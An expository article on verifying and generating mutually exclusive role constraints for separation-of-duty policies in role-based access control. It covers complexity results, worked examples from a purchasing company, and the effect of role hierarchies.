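- The question is whether every user assignment UA for which the state ⟨UA, PA, RH⟩ satisfies all the constraints also makes that state safe under all the policies.

The input describes roles, permissions and rules, but no users, so a "yes" answer applies to any set of users, however administrators assign their roles. The definition sets no limit on the number of users, so there are infinitely many user assignments to consider. A program can verify several policies one at a time, so it is enough to understand the problem for a single policy.

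### Small counterexamples

A counterexample is a user assignment that satisfies every constraint but violates the policy.

If an organization with 40,000 users has an assignment that satisfies the constraints but violates the policy, then some k−1 of its users together hold every permission the policy lists. If we delete everyone else from the record, those k−1 users still violate the policy. They also still satisfy the constraints, because each constraint applies to one user at a time. So if there is any counterexample, there is one with only k−1 users.

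We can trim the counterexample further by keeping, for each listed permission, one role assignment that gives the permission to one of these users, and deleting all the other assignments. Taking a role away from someone can't make them violate an exclusion constraint, so the result is still a counterexample. It has at most n role assignments, one for each permission.

Every "no" answer to the verification problem has a short proof, so the problem is in coNP. For example, Alice and Bob's four role assignments at the purchasing company are enough to prove that smer({Engineering, Accounting, Finance}, 2) can't safely replace c1.

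Small counterexamples also make the search finite. The users' names don't matter, so a program only needs to consider which sets of roles k−1 users could have. The purchasing company's five roles that carry permissions form 32 sets. The constraints c1, c2 and c3 allow only 13 of them: Finance alone, and the 12 sets without Finance that contain at most one of Warehouse and Accounting. None of the 13 provides both order and payment, and no two of them together provide all four permissions, so the constraints enforce both e2 and e1.

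This method works for five roles, but each additional role doubles the number of sets. The roughly 1,300 roles in use at Dresdner Bank form about 10³⁹¹ sets. A practical method has to avoid listing them all. Li and colleagues proved that no method can be fast on every instance unless P equals NP.

### Preventing one user from holding everything

The proof by Li and colleagues concerns what they call "arguably the simplest verification problem", in which there is one policy, with k = 2, and every constraint is a pairwise exclusion. They say these are the most common kinds of policy and constraint. The purchasing company's constraints have this form, since c1 is equivalent to three pairwise exclusions among Warehouse, Accounting and Finance.

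With k = 2, a counterexample is a single user who could collect all the listed permissions without belonging to two mutually exclusive roles.

It is easy to check whether exclusion constraints enforce a policy with two permissions. Suppose roles a, b and c carry permission p1, and roles d, e and f carry p2. To hold both permissions, a user needs one role from each group, which gives nine possible pairs. If the administrators declare all nine pairs mutually exclusive, the constraints enforce the policy. If they leave out one pair, such as c and f, a user can take both roles and hold both permissions without violating a constraint. Verification therefore only requires looking up each pair in the list of exclusions. The company's policy e2 has only two such pairs.

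A third permission makes this harder. Suppose roles g, h and i carry p3, and the policy says that nobody may hold all three permissions. The administrators could again use nine exclusions, but arrange them like this:

| Role | Mutually exclusive with |
|---|---|
| a | d, e, f |
| b | g, h, i |
| c | d, e, f |

The constraints enforce the policy, but an auditor who examined the permissions two at a time would find that they don't separate any pair. A user can hold p1 and p2 by joining b and d, p1 and p3 by joining a and g, or p2 and p3 by joining d and g. No user can hold all three, because p1 comes only from a, b or c. Joining a or c rules out every role that carries p2, and joining b rules out every role that carries p3. All nine exclusions are necessary. Without the one between a and d, for example, a user could join a, d and g and hold all three permissions.

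In this example, the role that supplies p1 determines which other permission is unavailable. With more permissions, choosing a role for p1 may leave only one possible role for p2, which may in turn leave only one for p3, and so on. A program may reach the twentieth permission and then have to go back and change its first choice. If each of n permissions belongs to three roles, there are 3ⁿ ways to choose one role for each permission. That is 27 for three permissions, about 3.5 billion for 20, and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for 40. A machine that tests a billion choices a second would need a few seconds for 20 permissions and about 385 years for 40.

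This shows only that trying every choice is slow. To show that the problem itself is hard, Li and colleagues translate a form of SAT into it.

### From satisfiability to verification

This form of SAT allows two kinds of clauses. A positive clause has three variables without "not", such as "x or y or z". A negative clause has two variables, each with "not", such as "(not u) or (not x)".

These restrictions don't make SAT easier. Ordinary SAT with three alternatives in each clause is NP-complete, and one can rewrite it to meet them. The rewriting replaces each negated variable, such as "not x", with a new variable u and adds the negative clause "(not u) or (not x)", which means that u can be true only if x is false.

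If some setting satisfies the original formula, then giving each new variable the opposite value of the variable it replaces satisfies the new formula. Conversely, suppose a setting satisfies the new formula. If a clause is true because u is true, then x must be false, so "not x" makes the original clause true. Therefore, either both formulas can be satisfied or neither can. The rewriting is fast because it adds at most three variables and three clauses for each original clause.

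The translation from this form of SAT into the verification problem has four steps:

1. For each variable, create a role.
2. For each positive clause, create a permission and assign it to the three roles for the variables in the clause.
3. For each negative clause, declare the roles for its two variables mutually exclusive.
4. Write a policy that lists all the permissions, with k = 2.

Take a formula with the clauses "x or y or z" and "(not x) or (not y) or z". The first clause is already positive. In the second, u replaces "not x" and v replaces "not y", which requires two negative clauses. The result is a system with five roles:

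| Clause after rewriting | Part of the role-based system |
|---|---|
| x or y or z | Roles x, y and z carry p1 |
| u or v or z | Roles u, v and z carry p2 |
| (not u) or (not x) | Roles u and x are mutually exclusive |
| (not v) or (not y) | Roles v and y are mutually exclusive |

Each setting of the variables describes one possible user, who belongs to exactly the roles whose variables are true. A positive clause is true if the user holds its permission, and a negative clause is true if the user obeys its exclusion. A setting that satisfies the whole formula describes a user who holds every permission without violating an exclusion. In the example, setting x and v to true and the other variables to false satisfies all four clauses. The corresponding user gets p1 from one role and p2 from the other, and the two roles aren't mutually exclusive, so the constraints don't enforce the policy.

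In general, the constraints enforce the policy exactly when no setting satisfies the formula. Verification is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Since verification is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete, even for pairwise exclusions and a policy with k = 2.

Verification can be hard even when every role has few permissions. *Monotone 3-Sat-4 is NP-complete* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-complete when every clause has three different variables, either all negated or all not negated, and no variable appears more than four times in the formula. Li and colleagues' method also works on these formulas. Each appearance of an original variable gives its role either one permission or one exclusion, and each new variable's role has one of each. Verification is therefore coNP-complete even if every permission belongs to exactly three roles and no role has more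 than four permissions and exclusions in total. The difficulty comes from how the roles are connected, so an administrator who reviewed them one at a time would not see it.

Two other limits do make this case easier. If no permission belongs to more than two roles, every clause has at most two alternatives, and the fast algorithm for that kind of SAT can verify the constraints. The purchasing company meets this limit because two roles carry the order permission and each other permission belongs to only one role. The second limit is on the length of the policy. Li and colleagues point out in their 2004 paper that the translation produces policies with an unbounded number of permissions, so the theorem doesn't rule out fast verification for a task that needs only a few.

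### When every permission has its own role

In the translation from SAT, several roles carry the same permission, and it is hard to choose which of them to use. An organization might try to avoid this difficulty by giving each permission to only one role. Complete exclusion, which Kuhn (1997) proposed, requires this for every permission that belongs to a mutually exclusive role.

Suppose each permission in the policy belongs to exactly one role, and each of these roles carries only one of the policy's permissions. A group of users then holds all the permissions exactly when its members together belong to all the roles. The policy is therefore equivalent to what Li and colleagues call a role-level requirement, under which no k−1 users together may belong to all the listed roles.

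Verifying pairwise exclusions is trivial when k = 2. To violate the policy, a single user would have to belong to every listed role, and an exclusion between any two of those roles prevents that.

With k = 3, a program has to determine whether two users could divide the roles between them. It can start by giving any role to the first user. Every role that is exclusive with that one must go to the second user, every role exclusive with those must go to the first, and so on. When no remaining role is exclusive with an assigned one, the program starts again with any role that is left. Every assignment after a starting choice is forced, so if the program has to give one user two mutually exclusive roles, no division exists and the constraints enforce the policy. This procedure takes polynomial time.

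With k = 4, there are three users. If the first user has a role, a role exclusive with it can go to either the second or the third, so the program again has to choose. In the journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues prove that verification is coNP-complete in this case. They needed a separate proof because the translation from SAT depends on permissions that several roles share.

This proof uses graph three-colouring. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. The question is whether one can colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete. The translation is short:

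1. For each point, create a role with its own permission.
2. For each line, declare the roles at its two ends mutually exclusive.
3. Write a policy that lists all the permissions, with k = 4.

If the graph has a valid colouring, one user can take all the red roles, another the green roles and a third the blue roles. No line joins two points of the same colour, so no user has two mutually exclusive roles. Together, the three users hold every permission, which violates the policy.

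Conversely, suppose three users together have all the roles without breaking an exclusion. One can then give each point the colour of any user who has its role. The two ends of a line always get different colours, because otherwise one user would have two mutually exclusive roles. So the constraints enforce the policy exactly when the graph has no valid three-colouring.

### A wheel of six roles

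An auditor can show that a task needs four users by finding four roles that are all mutually exclusive. No user can have two of them, so it takes four users to cover them. Constraint c1 enforces e1 in the same way, with three roles. If every case had such a group of roles, an auditor could prove that constraints enforce a policy just by pointing to the group.

But constraints can require four users without any such group. Take six roles, each with its own permission. Role H is the hub of a wheel, and R1 to R5 form the rim. The hub is exclusive with every rim role, and each rim role is exclusive with its two neighbours:

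| Role | Mutually exclusive with |
|---|---|
| H | R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 |
| R1 | H, R2, R5 |
| R2 | H, R1, R3 |
| R3 | H, R2, R4 |
| R4 | H, R3, R5 |
| R5 | H, R4, R1 |

Covering the rim takes at least three users. With only two, if the first user takes R1, the second must take R2, the first must take R3, and the second must take R4. Neither can then take R5, because it is exclusive with both R4 and R1. Whoever takes H can't have any rim role, so covering the whole wheel takes at least four users. The ten exclusions therefore enforce a policy that lists all six permissions and has k = 4.

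However, no four of the roles are all exclusive with each other. Any four would include at least three rim roles. Each rim role is exclusive with only two others on the rim, and those two aren't exclusive with each other. R1, for example, is exclusive with R2 and R5, but a user may belong to both R2 and R5. An auditor who looked only for four mutually exclusive roles would wrongly conclude that three users could get around the constraints.

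Every exclusion in the wheel is necessary. Removing one from the rim or one between the hub and the rim lets three users cover all the roles:

| Removed exclusion | First user | Second user | Third user |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R5 | R1, R3, R5 | R2, R4 | H |
| H and R1 | H, R1 | R2, R4 | R3, R5 |

The wheel is symmetrical, so removing any other exclusion on the rim or at the hub has the same effect. An administrator who deleted one of the ten exclusions because it seemed redundant would break the policy.

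A few sentences can prove that the wheel needs four users, but larger systems may have no comparably short proof. If every set of constraints that enforces a policy had a short, quickly checkable proof that it does so, then so would every "yes" answer to every problem in coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The hub also gives a way to extend the hardness results to larger k. Any system can be given a new role that is exclusive with all the others and is the only source of a new permission. That permission is added to the policy, and k is raised by one. Someone has to take the new role and can't help with anything else, so the remaining users face the original problem. The translation from SAT therefore proves hardness for every k ≥ 2, and the translation from three-colouring for every k ≥ 4.

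### Checking users and verifying constraints at k = 2

The table compares the safety check with the verification of pairwise exclusions in a system without a role hierarchy. "Polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed value of k:

| k | Safety check | Verification, permissions shared among roles | Verification, one role per permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial |
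| 3 | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial |
| Any fixed value from 4 upwards | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| No fixed limit | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The contrast is sharpest at k = 2. The safety check only has to examine existing users, one at a time. Verifying constraints for the same policy requires considering every user the rules would allow, and the number of possible role combinations can grow exponentially with the number of roles. An organization may therefore be able to show easily that none of its 40,000 employees violates a policy, but find it very hard to show that its constraints would prevent a new employee from violating it.

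This weakens an argument for exclusion constraints that Li and colleagues describe, which is that checking constraints is fast while the safety check is coNP-complete in general. For a policy with k = 2, the safety check is fast too, so switching to constraints replaces an easy check with constraints that are easy to check repeatedly but may be very hard to set up correctly.

Li and colleagues wrote their 2004 paper partly to examine a claim they quote from a 2003 textbook, in which Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Chandramouli praised role-based access control because it could implement separation-of-duty rules "in a natural and efficient way". They knew of no one who had asked how to verify that a given set of exclusion constraints enforces a given policy, although researchers had studied such constraints for more than a decade.

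Li and colleagues called the hardness of the simplest case surprising. In both versions of the paper, they wrote that it cast doubt on whether using exclusion constraints for separation of duty is effective, an approach the literature had adopted "without being questioned for years". In the journal version, they added that, judged by complexity alone, checking safety directly is better than verifying constraints when k is small.

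Unless P equals NP, the theorem rules out a general procedure that can always tell quickly whether a set of constraints enforces a policy. The particular constraints an organization uses may still enforce its policy, and may even be easy to verify. Li and colleagues defended exclusion constraints, partly because user assignments change more often than anything that would require a new verification, and partly because an organization can derive constraints from the policy instead of writing them by hand and verifying them afterwards.

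## Generating constraints instead of verifying them

An organization doesn't need to verify its exclusion constraints if it generates them from the policy using a method that always produces correct ones. Li and colleagues compared this approach with verifying constraints and with checking safety directly, and found it the most promising of the three, provided that generating the constraints is fast. Their method first translates the policy's requirements about permissions into requirements about roles, then chooses constraints that enforce those role requirements. Before either step, the organization needs to know whether any constraints could enforce the policy.

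### Policies that no constraint can enforce

If the purchasing company lets engineers confirm deliveries and match invoices as well as order goods, Engineering has three of the four purchasing permissions and Finance has the fourth. One employee in Engineering and another in Finance can then complete a purchase together, although e1 requires three people. An exclusion constraint limits which roles one person can combine, so it can't stop two people who have one sensitive role each.

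The same thing happens whenever k−1 roles together carry every permission the policy lists, because k−1 users can take one role each. Li and colleagues give the exact condition. No set of constraints enforces ssod({p1, ..., pn}, k) if and only if there are k−1 roles such that:

- together they carry all of p1, ..., pn, and
- none of them is senior to another role.

The second clause rules out enforcing a policy by making a role unusable. Engineering is senior to Employee, so if the company declared those two roles mutually exclusive, e1 would be enforced only because nobody could join Engineering.

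To prove that every other policy is enforceable, Li and colleagues declare every pair of roles mutually exclusive. Each user can then have only one role, and that role must have no juniors. A group of k−1 users has at most k−1 such roles, which by assumption together lack at least one of the permissions. Pairwise exclusions are therefore enough for any enforceable policy, but excluding every pair is rarely practical. Dresdner Bank, for example, let employees have up to four roles.

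Li and colleagues also proved that testing whether a policy is enforceable is coNP-complete. The proof translates set cover into this test much as it does for the safety check, but each set becomes a role instead of a user. The sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} become three roles that carry the corresponding permissions, and a budget of two becomes k = 3. The first and third roles together carry all four permissions, so no constraints can enforce the policy.

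The test is usually easier than the safety check because organizations have far fewer roles than users. The roughly 1,300 roles in use at Dresdner Bank form about 365 million groups of three and 1.2 × 10¹¹ groups of four. At a billion groups a second, trying them all takes less than a second for k = 4 and about two minutes for k = 5. Trying all the groups of the bank's users takes hours for k = 4 and years for k = 5. For policies with few permissions, the table of permission subsets also works for this test, with roles in place of users.

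### From permissions to roles

The first step of the derivation produces role-level requirements, which Li and colleagues write as rssod({r1, ..., rm}, k). For each policy, the method finds every minimal set of roles that together carry all the listed permissions, and writes one requirement for each set with the same k. "Minimal" means that removing any role from the set would leave a permission missing. The purchasing company's two policies produce four requirements:

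| Policy | Minimal set of roles | k |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting, Finance | 3 |
| e1 | Quality, Warehouse, Accounting, Finance | 3 |
| e2 | Engineering, Finance | 2 |
| e2 | Quality, Finance | 2 |

A state is safe under the policies exactly when it meets all the requirements. If k−1 users together belong to every role in one of the sets, they hold all the permissions, which violates the policy. Conversely, if k−1 users hold all the permissions, their roles together carry all those permissions. Removing unnecessary roles one at a time leaves a minimal set, and the users together still belong to every role in it.

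This equivalence fails if some k−1 roles carry all the permissions. Li and colleagues' definition then returns an empty set of requirements, which every state meets, including states that violate the policy. Their theorem omits this exception. A single policy of this kind also erases the requirements for every other policy in the input. The method can also return an empty set when one of the permissions belongs to no role, but this case is harmless because nobody can complete the task, so every state is safe. A program should report an error in the first case so that an administrator doesn't mistake it for the second.

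An administrator can also use the translation to find the exclusion that was missing after the company let Engineering confirm receipt. That change makes {Engineering, Accounting, Finance} a minimal set for e1. The set has three roles and k = 3, so nobody may have two of them. The existing constraints exclude Finance from the other two roles, so the missing exclusion is between Engineering and Accounting.

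### The number of requirements

The list of requirements can be very long. Suppose each of n permissions belongs to l roles, and no role carries more than one of them. A minimal set then consists of one role for each permission, so there are lⁿ minimal sets. If some roles carry several of the permissions, there may be fewer minimal sets but not more, because each set can still be formed by choosing one role for each permission. Any role in the set that wasn't chosen would be unnecessary, so the set wouldn't be minimal.

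The translation produces 27 requirements for the earlier example with roles a to i, where nine exclusions were enough. For 20 permissions in three roles each, it produces about 3.5 billion. A SAT solver may be able to verify a set of constraints for such a policy without checking every combination of roles, but a program that generates constraints this way has to write out every requirement. This approach may therefore only shift the computation from verification to generation.

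A long list of constraints also slows down the routine checks that were supposed to be easy. Checking one user's new role takes time proportional to the number of constraints, so billions of constraints would make every new assignment slow. For policies with k = 2, the list has no advantage to make up for this, because a user breaks one of the generated constraints exactly when that user holds all the permissions, and a program can check that directly.

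Generation works best when few roles carry each sensitive permission, as at the purchasing company.

### Precise and minimal constraints

Several sets of constraints may enforce the same requirements, but some forbid more harmless arrangements than others. Ideally, the constraints forbid none. Li and colleagues say that constraints *precisely enforce* a requirement if they enforce it and allow every safe state in which each listed role has at least one member.

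The condition about members excludes states with vacant roles, because a constraint can forbid some of these states even though they are safe. Take rssod({r1, r2, r3}, 3) and the constraint smer({r1, r2, r3}, 2). If one user has r1 and r2 and nobody has r3, the state is safe but violates the constraint. As soon as anyone joins r3, two users are enough to cover all three roles, and the policy requires three. The constraint is therefore no stricter than necessary when every role has a member.

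Precise enforcement of a requirement with n roles is possible in two cases:

- If k = 2, the constraint smer({r1, ..., rn}, n) forbids any user from having all the roles, which is what the requirement says.
- If k = n, the constraint smer({r1, ..., rn}, 2) forbids any user from having two of the roles. If one user had two and each other role had a member, n−1 users would cover them all.

The University System of Georgia's rule on the four purchasing powers has k = 2. If each power belonged to its own role, the precise constraint would forbid only the combination of all four roles. A system that supports only pairwise exclusions would have to forbid some pair of roles, even for employees who had neither of the other two.

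Li and colleagues prove that precise enforcement is impossible when 2 < k < n. The purchasing company shows why. Both of these arrangements are safe under e1:

| Arrangement | Alice | Bob | Third employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Warehouse, Finance | Accounting | Carl: Engineering |
| Second | Warehouse | Accounting, Engineering | Dana: Finance |

Precise constraints would have to allow Alice's roles in the first arrangement and Bob's in the second. Constraints apply to one user at a time, so they would also have to allow a company where Alice had Warehouse and Finance while Bob had Accounting and Engineering. The two of them could then complete a purchase on their own. Any constraints that enforce e1 must therefore forbid at least one of the harmless arrangements.

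In such cases, one can at best avoid unnecessary strictness. One set of constraints is more restrictive than another if every state that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not vice versa. A set is *minimal* for a requirement if it enforces the requirement and no less restrictive set does. A requirement can have several minimal sets that forbid different harmless arrangements, and the administrator has to choose among them.

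### The generation formula

To find minimal constraints, Li and colleagues use what amounts to the pigeonhole principle: if there are more items than a set of boxes can hold, at least one item is left over. Here the boxes are users and the items are roles. Under a constraint smer(R′, t), each user can have at most t−1 of the roles in R′, so k−1 users can cover at most (k−1)(t−1) of them. If R′ contains one more role than that, the group must miss at least one. The constraint should therefore list

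m = (k−1)(t−1) + 1

roles. With fewer, k−1 users could cover them all. With more, the constraint would restrict some roles unnecessarily.

The m roles must come from the n roles in the requirement, so t can be at most ⌊(n−1)/(k−1)⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For k ≥ 3, the algorithm goes through every t from 2 to this limit and outputs one constraint for each way of choosing m of the n roles. For k = 2, it outputs only the precise constraint, because the other values of t would give stricter constraints.

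Take a requirement with five roles, A to E, and k = 3. The limit on t is ⌊4/2⌋ + 1 = 3, which gives eleven possible constraints:

| t | Roles listed (m) | Number of constraints | Effect of each constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | A user may have at most one of the three listed roles |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | A user may have at most two of the five roles |

Any one of the eleven constraints is enough on its own. For example, under smer({A, B, C}, 2), two users can have at most two of the roles A, B and C. Under the constraint with t = 3, two users can have at most four of the five roles. Neither constraint is more restrictive than the other, because the first lets one user have A, D and E but not A and B, while the constraint with t = 3 allows A and B but not A, D and E.

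Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every minimal answer that consists of a single constraint. They leave the choice to the administrator, who may want to keep a particular role unrestricted. There can be many answers to choose from; a requirement with ten roles and k = 4 has 331.

At the purchasing company, each of the two requirements from e1 has four answers. Constraint c1, which lists Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, is an answer to both. The requirements from e2 have one answer each, c2 and c3. The algorithm can therefore produce the three constraints the company used earlier, this time without a separate proof that they work.

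### Answers that combine several constraints

The algorithm leaves out minimal sets of several constraints. *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty* (Chen and Li, 2006) describes a tool that also finds these. Chen and Li gave it four roles with one permission each and a policy that required three users for all four permissions. The formula gives four single constraints here, but the tool found eight minimal sets.

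A short calculation explains the number. The constraints have to prevent two users from dividing the four roles between them. If one user took three roles and the other took one, no constraint could forbid the single role, so the constraints must forbid every combination of three. The users could also take two roles each, which they can do in three ways:

| First user | Second user |
|---|---|
| Engineering, Warehouse | Accounting, Finance |
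| Engineering, Accounting | Warehouse, Finance |
| Engineering, Finance | Warehouse, Accounting |

The constraints must forbid at least one of the two pairs in each row, and choosing one pair per row gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices. In four of them, the forbidden pairs are all the pairs among three roles, such as Warehouse, Accounting and Finance. These are the four answers from the formula, and they already forbid every combination of three roles. In the other four, one role is exclusive with each of the others, and those three need an extra constraint so that no user has all three.

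This second pattern suits the purchasing company, because e2 already requires Finance to be exclusive with Engineering and Quality. The company could use these constraints:

- Finance is mutually exclusive with each of Engineering, Quality, Warehouse and Accounting.
- Nobody may have all three of Engineering, Warehouse and Accounting.
- Nobody may have all three of Quality, Warehouse and Accounting.

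Whoever authorizes payment can't do any other step, and the remaining steps take at least two people, so both policies hold. These constraints are less restrictive than c1, c2 and c3 because they let someone hold both Warehouse and Accounting, which c1 forbade even where it was harmless.

Constraint c1 is minimal for each requirement from e1 considered alone, but the company also has c2 and c3, which make part of c1 unnecessary. Li and colleagues identified handling several policies together as an open problem. Chen and Li's tool takes all the policies together as input, so it can find less restrictive combinations like this one.

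The tool offers two methods. One starts with the strictest usable constraints and weakens or removes them until any further change would break a policy. The other starts with the administrator's existing constraints and adds more. It searches for a user assignment that satisfies the current constraints but violates a policy, then forbids one user's combination of roles. If the company began with only c2 and c3, the search might find an assignment with Alice in Warehouse and Finance, and Bob in Accounting and Quality. The administrator could choose which combination to forbid, and the tool would search again.

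Both methods repeatedly check whether a set of constraints enforces the requirements, so the tool still has to solve the verification problem, although the administrator doesn't. It uses MiniSAT, an open-source SAT solver, for each check. Chen and Li published the output for two examples, with four and seven roles, and gave no running times, so their results don't show how well the tool would handle a large organization.

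### Restricting which roles carry a permission

Generating constraints takes the assignment of permissions to roles as given. Kuhn's 1997 remedy, complete exclusion, instead restricts that assignment so that each privilege of a mutually exclusive role is available only through that role. If every permission in a policy is restricted this way, l equals 1 and the policy produces one role-level requirement instead of as many as lⁿ.

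Kuhn's proof that complete exclusion prevents one person from completing a task alone extends to policies that require more than two people. If the organization splits the task's privileges among k roles, and every pair of those roles is mutually exclusive, completing the task takes at least k people.

Kuhn compared this with a looser rule, partial exclusion, which only requires each of two exclusive roles to have a privilege that the other lacks. He proved that partial exclusion is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Engineering and Finance satisfy it, but before the company added c3, an employee in both Quality and Finance could pay for their own orders.

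The stricter rule is less flexible because it applies to every privilege of an exclusive role, including harmless ones. For example, Warehouse and Finance staff may both need to read purchase orders. If the two roles are exclusive, they can't both have that permission, so the company would have to give it to Employee or another role that isn't part of any exclusion. An organization with hundreds of existing roles would have to find and move every such shared privilege.

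Kuhn suggested giving each sensitive privilege that several roles need, such as ordering goods, its own role for the others to inherit. The company could create a Purchaser role with the order permission and make Engineering and Quality senior to it. Engineers and quality staff could still order goods, and a single exclusion between Purchaser and Finance would replace c2 and c3. However, nobody could then belong to a management role senior to both Purchaser and Finance, because membership would break the exclusion.

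## How role hierarchies change the problem

A management role above both Purchaser and Finance causes trouble only because roles can inherit from other roles. But verification is hard even without a hierarchy. The translations from satisfiability, three-colouring and set cover all produce systems in which no role is senior to any other, so an organization with a flat list of roles faces the same worst cases. Verification stays in coNP when a hierarchy is added, because counterexamples are still short.

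Hierarchies add a separate difficulty. Constraints can enforce a policy and also, without anyone noticing, make it impossible to join a senior role.

### Senior roles that nobody can join

Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a project supervisor role that is senior to two others, test engineer and programmer. Suppose the administrators declare test engineer and programmer mutually exclusive, so that nobody tests their own code. A supervisor belongs to both roles through the hierarchy and therefore breaks the rule. Sandhu and colleagues thought this might be acceptable in some cases and not in others, and they wanted their model to allow both possibilities. The definition of an exclusion constraint that Li and colleagues use counts inherited roles, so under that definition nobody can be a project supervisor.

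A routine check of the constraints may not reveal this, because it looks for users who break a rule, and a vacant role has no users. If the supervisor's post is empty when the administrators write the exclusion, every check will pass until they try to appoint someone. If the post is filled, the check will report the supervisor as a violator, and the administrators may conclude that this person has too many roles when the constraint is at fault.

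Kuhn proved in 1997 that two mutually exclusive roles can't have a common senior role. A system with even one exclusion therefore can't have a "root" role senior to all the others. A common junior role causes no conflict. Engineering and Finance can be mutually exclusive although both are senior to Employee, because joining Employee doesn't make anyone a member of either.

The ban on root roles is awkward for organizations that base their role hierarchy on their organization chart. *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control* (Moffett and Lupu, 1999) describes a chart with a Managing Director at the top, Sales and Finance Directors below, and an accounts payable clerk several levels down. If permissions pass up the chart, the Managing Director inherits all of them, so no one could hold that role if any two roles in the company were mutually exclusive.

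### A fast test for unusable roles

Chen and Li call a set of constraints *incompatible* with a role hierarchy if some role in the hierarchy cannot have any members without violating the constraints. Otherwise, the set is *compatible*.

This definition, like the verification problem, refers to every possible user assignment, but Chen and Li proved that a much simpler test gives the same answer. A set is incompatible exactly when it contains a constraint smer({r1, ..., rm}, t) such that t of the listed roles share a common senior role. A role counts as senior to itself, so an exclusion between Engineering and Employee also makes a set incompatible.

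If t of the roles in a constraint share a common senior role, anyone who joined that senior role would belong to all t and break the constraint. Conversely, suppose nobody can belong to some role r. Then a user assigned only to r must break a constraint. This user belongs only to r and its juniors, so t of the roles in that constraint must be among them, and r is their common senior.

To test compatibility, a program counts, for each constraint and each role, how many of the constraint's listed roles are either that role or junior to it. If any count reaches t, the constraint is incompatible. With the roughly 1,300 roles in use at Dresdner Bank and a thousand constraints, this would take 1.3 million counts. The test is fast because it only has to consider one user with one assigned role, whereas verification has to consider all the ways users might combine roles. The program can also test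 each constraint separately, because constraints that are individually compatible are always compatible together.

In a compatible system, an organization could fill every role at the same time by assigning each one to a different person. A small organization may not have enough people to do this.

The test can help an administrator choose between constraints that would otherwise be equally good. Suppose the purchasing company creates a Receiving Manager role that is senior to Warehouse and Accounting. Constraint c1 allows at most one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, so nobody could be a Receiving Manager. The company can replace c1 with the alternative pair from earlier:

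- smer({Engineering, Accounting, Finance}, 2)
- smer({Quality, Accounting, Finance}, 2)

A Receiving Manager belongs to only one role in each list, so the two constraints are compatible and together still enforce e1 and e2. The company could not have detected the problem with c1 from the generation formula. Chen and Li point out that the original method does not account for this interaction and can produce constraints that make roles unusable.

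### Enforcing a policy and implementing it

Chen and Li say that constraints *implement* a policy if they enforce it and are compatible with the role hierarchy. Some policies can be enforced only by constraints that are incompatible with the hierarchy.

Suppose the purchasing company creates a General Manager role that is senior to Engineering and Finance. The role would inherit permission to order goods and permission to authorize payment, and policy e2 forbids anyone to hold both. Constraints c2 and c3 still enforce e2, but only by preventing anyone from holding the new role. If the company deletes c2, it can appoint a General Manager, who can then order goods and authorize payment for them. No set of constraints can implement e2, because any set that leaves the role usable must allow a user whose only assigned role is General Manager, and that user alone violates e2.

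In general, no constraints implement ssod({p1, ..., pn}, k) if and only if some k−1 roles together carry all n permissions, counting inherited ones. The condition for enforcing a policy covered only roles with no juniors, because constraints could disable the rest. Implementing a policy requires every role to be usable, so every role counts, and compatible constraints can't stop k−1 users from taking one role each.

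To prove the converse, Chen and Li construct the strictest compatible set of constraints, which forbids every combination of roles that has no common senior. Each user's roles then all lie at or below a single role, which has every permission the user has. If k−1 users could violate the policy, k−1 such roles would together have all the permissions in the policy. The strictest set therefore implements the policy whenever no k−1 roles together have all those permissions.

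Deciding whether a policy can be implemented is coNP-complete in general, like deciding whether it can be enforced.

Senior roles that are harmless separately can make a policy impossible to implement when they exist together. The company can implement e1, which requires three people for a purchase, if it has a General Manager or a Receiving Manager but not both. If it has both roles, the General Manager can order and pay, and the Receiving Manager can confirm receipt and match the invoice. Two people can then complete a purchase, and no compatible constraint can prevent it.

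### Four sets of constraints for one hierarchy

Chen and Li compare four possible sets of constraints for a small system with five roles. Role r4 is senior to r1 and r2, and there are no other seniority relations:

| Role | Its own permissions | Inherited permissions |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | p1 | none |
| r2 | p2 | none |
| r3 | p3, p4 | none |
| r4 | p3 | p1, p2 |
| r5 | p4 | none |

The policy is ssod({p1, p2, p3, p4}, 2), so no single user may hold all four permissions. No single role has all four, so some set of constraints can implement the policy.

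Anyone who holds p1 and p2 must belong to r1 and r2, either directly or through r4. To add p3 and p4, they need either r3, which carries both, or r4 together with r5. A user therefore violates the policy exactly when they belong to all of r1, r2 and r3, or to all of r1, r2, r4 and r5. This makes it easy to check the four sets:

| Set | Constraints | Enforces the policy? | Leaves every role usable? |
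|---|---|---|---|
| A | smer({r1, r2, r3}, 3) and smer({r1, r2, r4, r5}, 4) | Yes | Yes |
| B | smer({r3, r4}, 2) and smer({r1, r2, r5}, 3) | No | Yes |
| C | smer({r1, r3}, 2) and smer({r2, r5}, 2) | Yes | Yes |
| D | smer({r1, r2}, 2) | Yes | No |

Set A implements the policy by forbidding only the two dangerous combinations. The set is compatible because no role is senior to all the roles in either constraint.

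Set B stops a user from joining both r3 and r4, which together give all four permissions, but it misses another violation. A user can join r1, r2 and r3 directly and hold the same four permissions. This breaks neither constraint, because the user has only one of r3 and r4, and only two of r1, r2 and r5. The set would work if users could get r1 and r2 only through r4, but administrators can also assign those roles separately.

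Set C implements the policy, because each dangerous combination contains one of its forbidden pairs, but it is too strict. A user with r1, r3 and r5 lacks p2 and is therefore harmless, yet breaks the exclusion between r1 and r3. (Chen and Li write in their explanation that this user violates the set by having r1 and r2, but their own user assignment doesn't include r2. Their conclusion is still correct.)

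Set D is the shortest, and it enforces the policy because both dangerous combinations include r1 and r2. But r4 is senior to both r1 and r2, so nobody could ever join r4 under Set D. An administrator who didn't run the compatibility test might well prefer Set D to Set C, since it also allows the harmless user whom Set C forbids.

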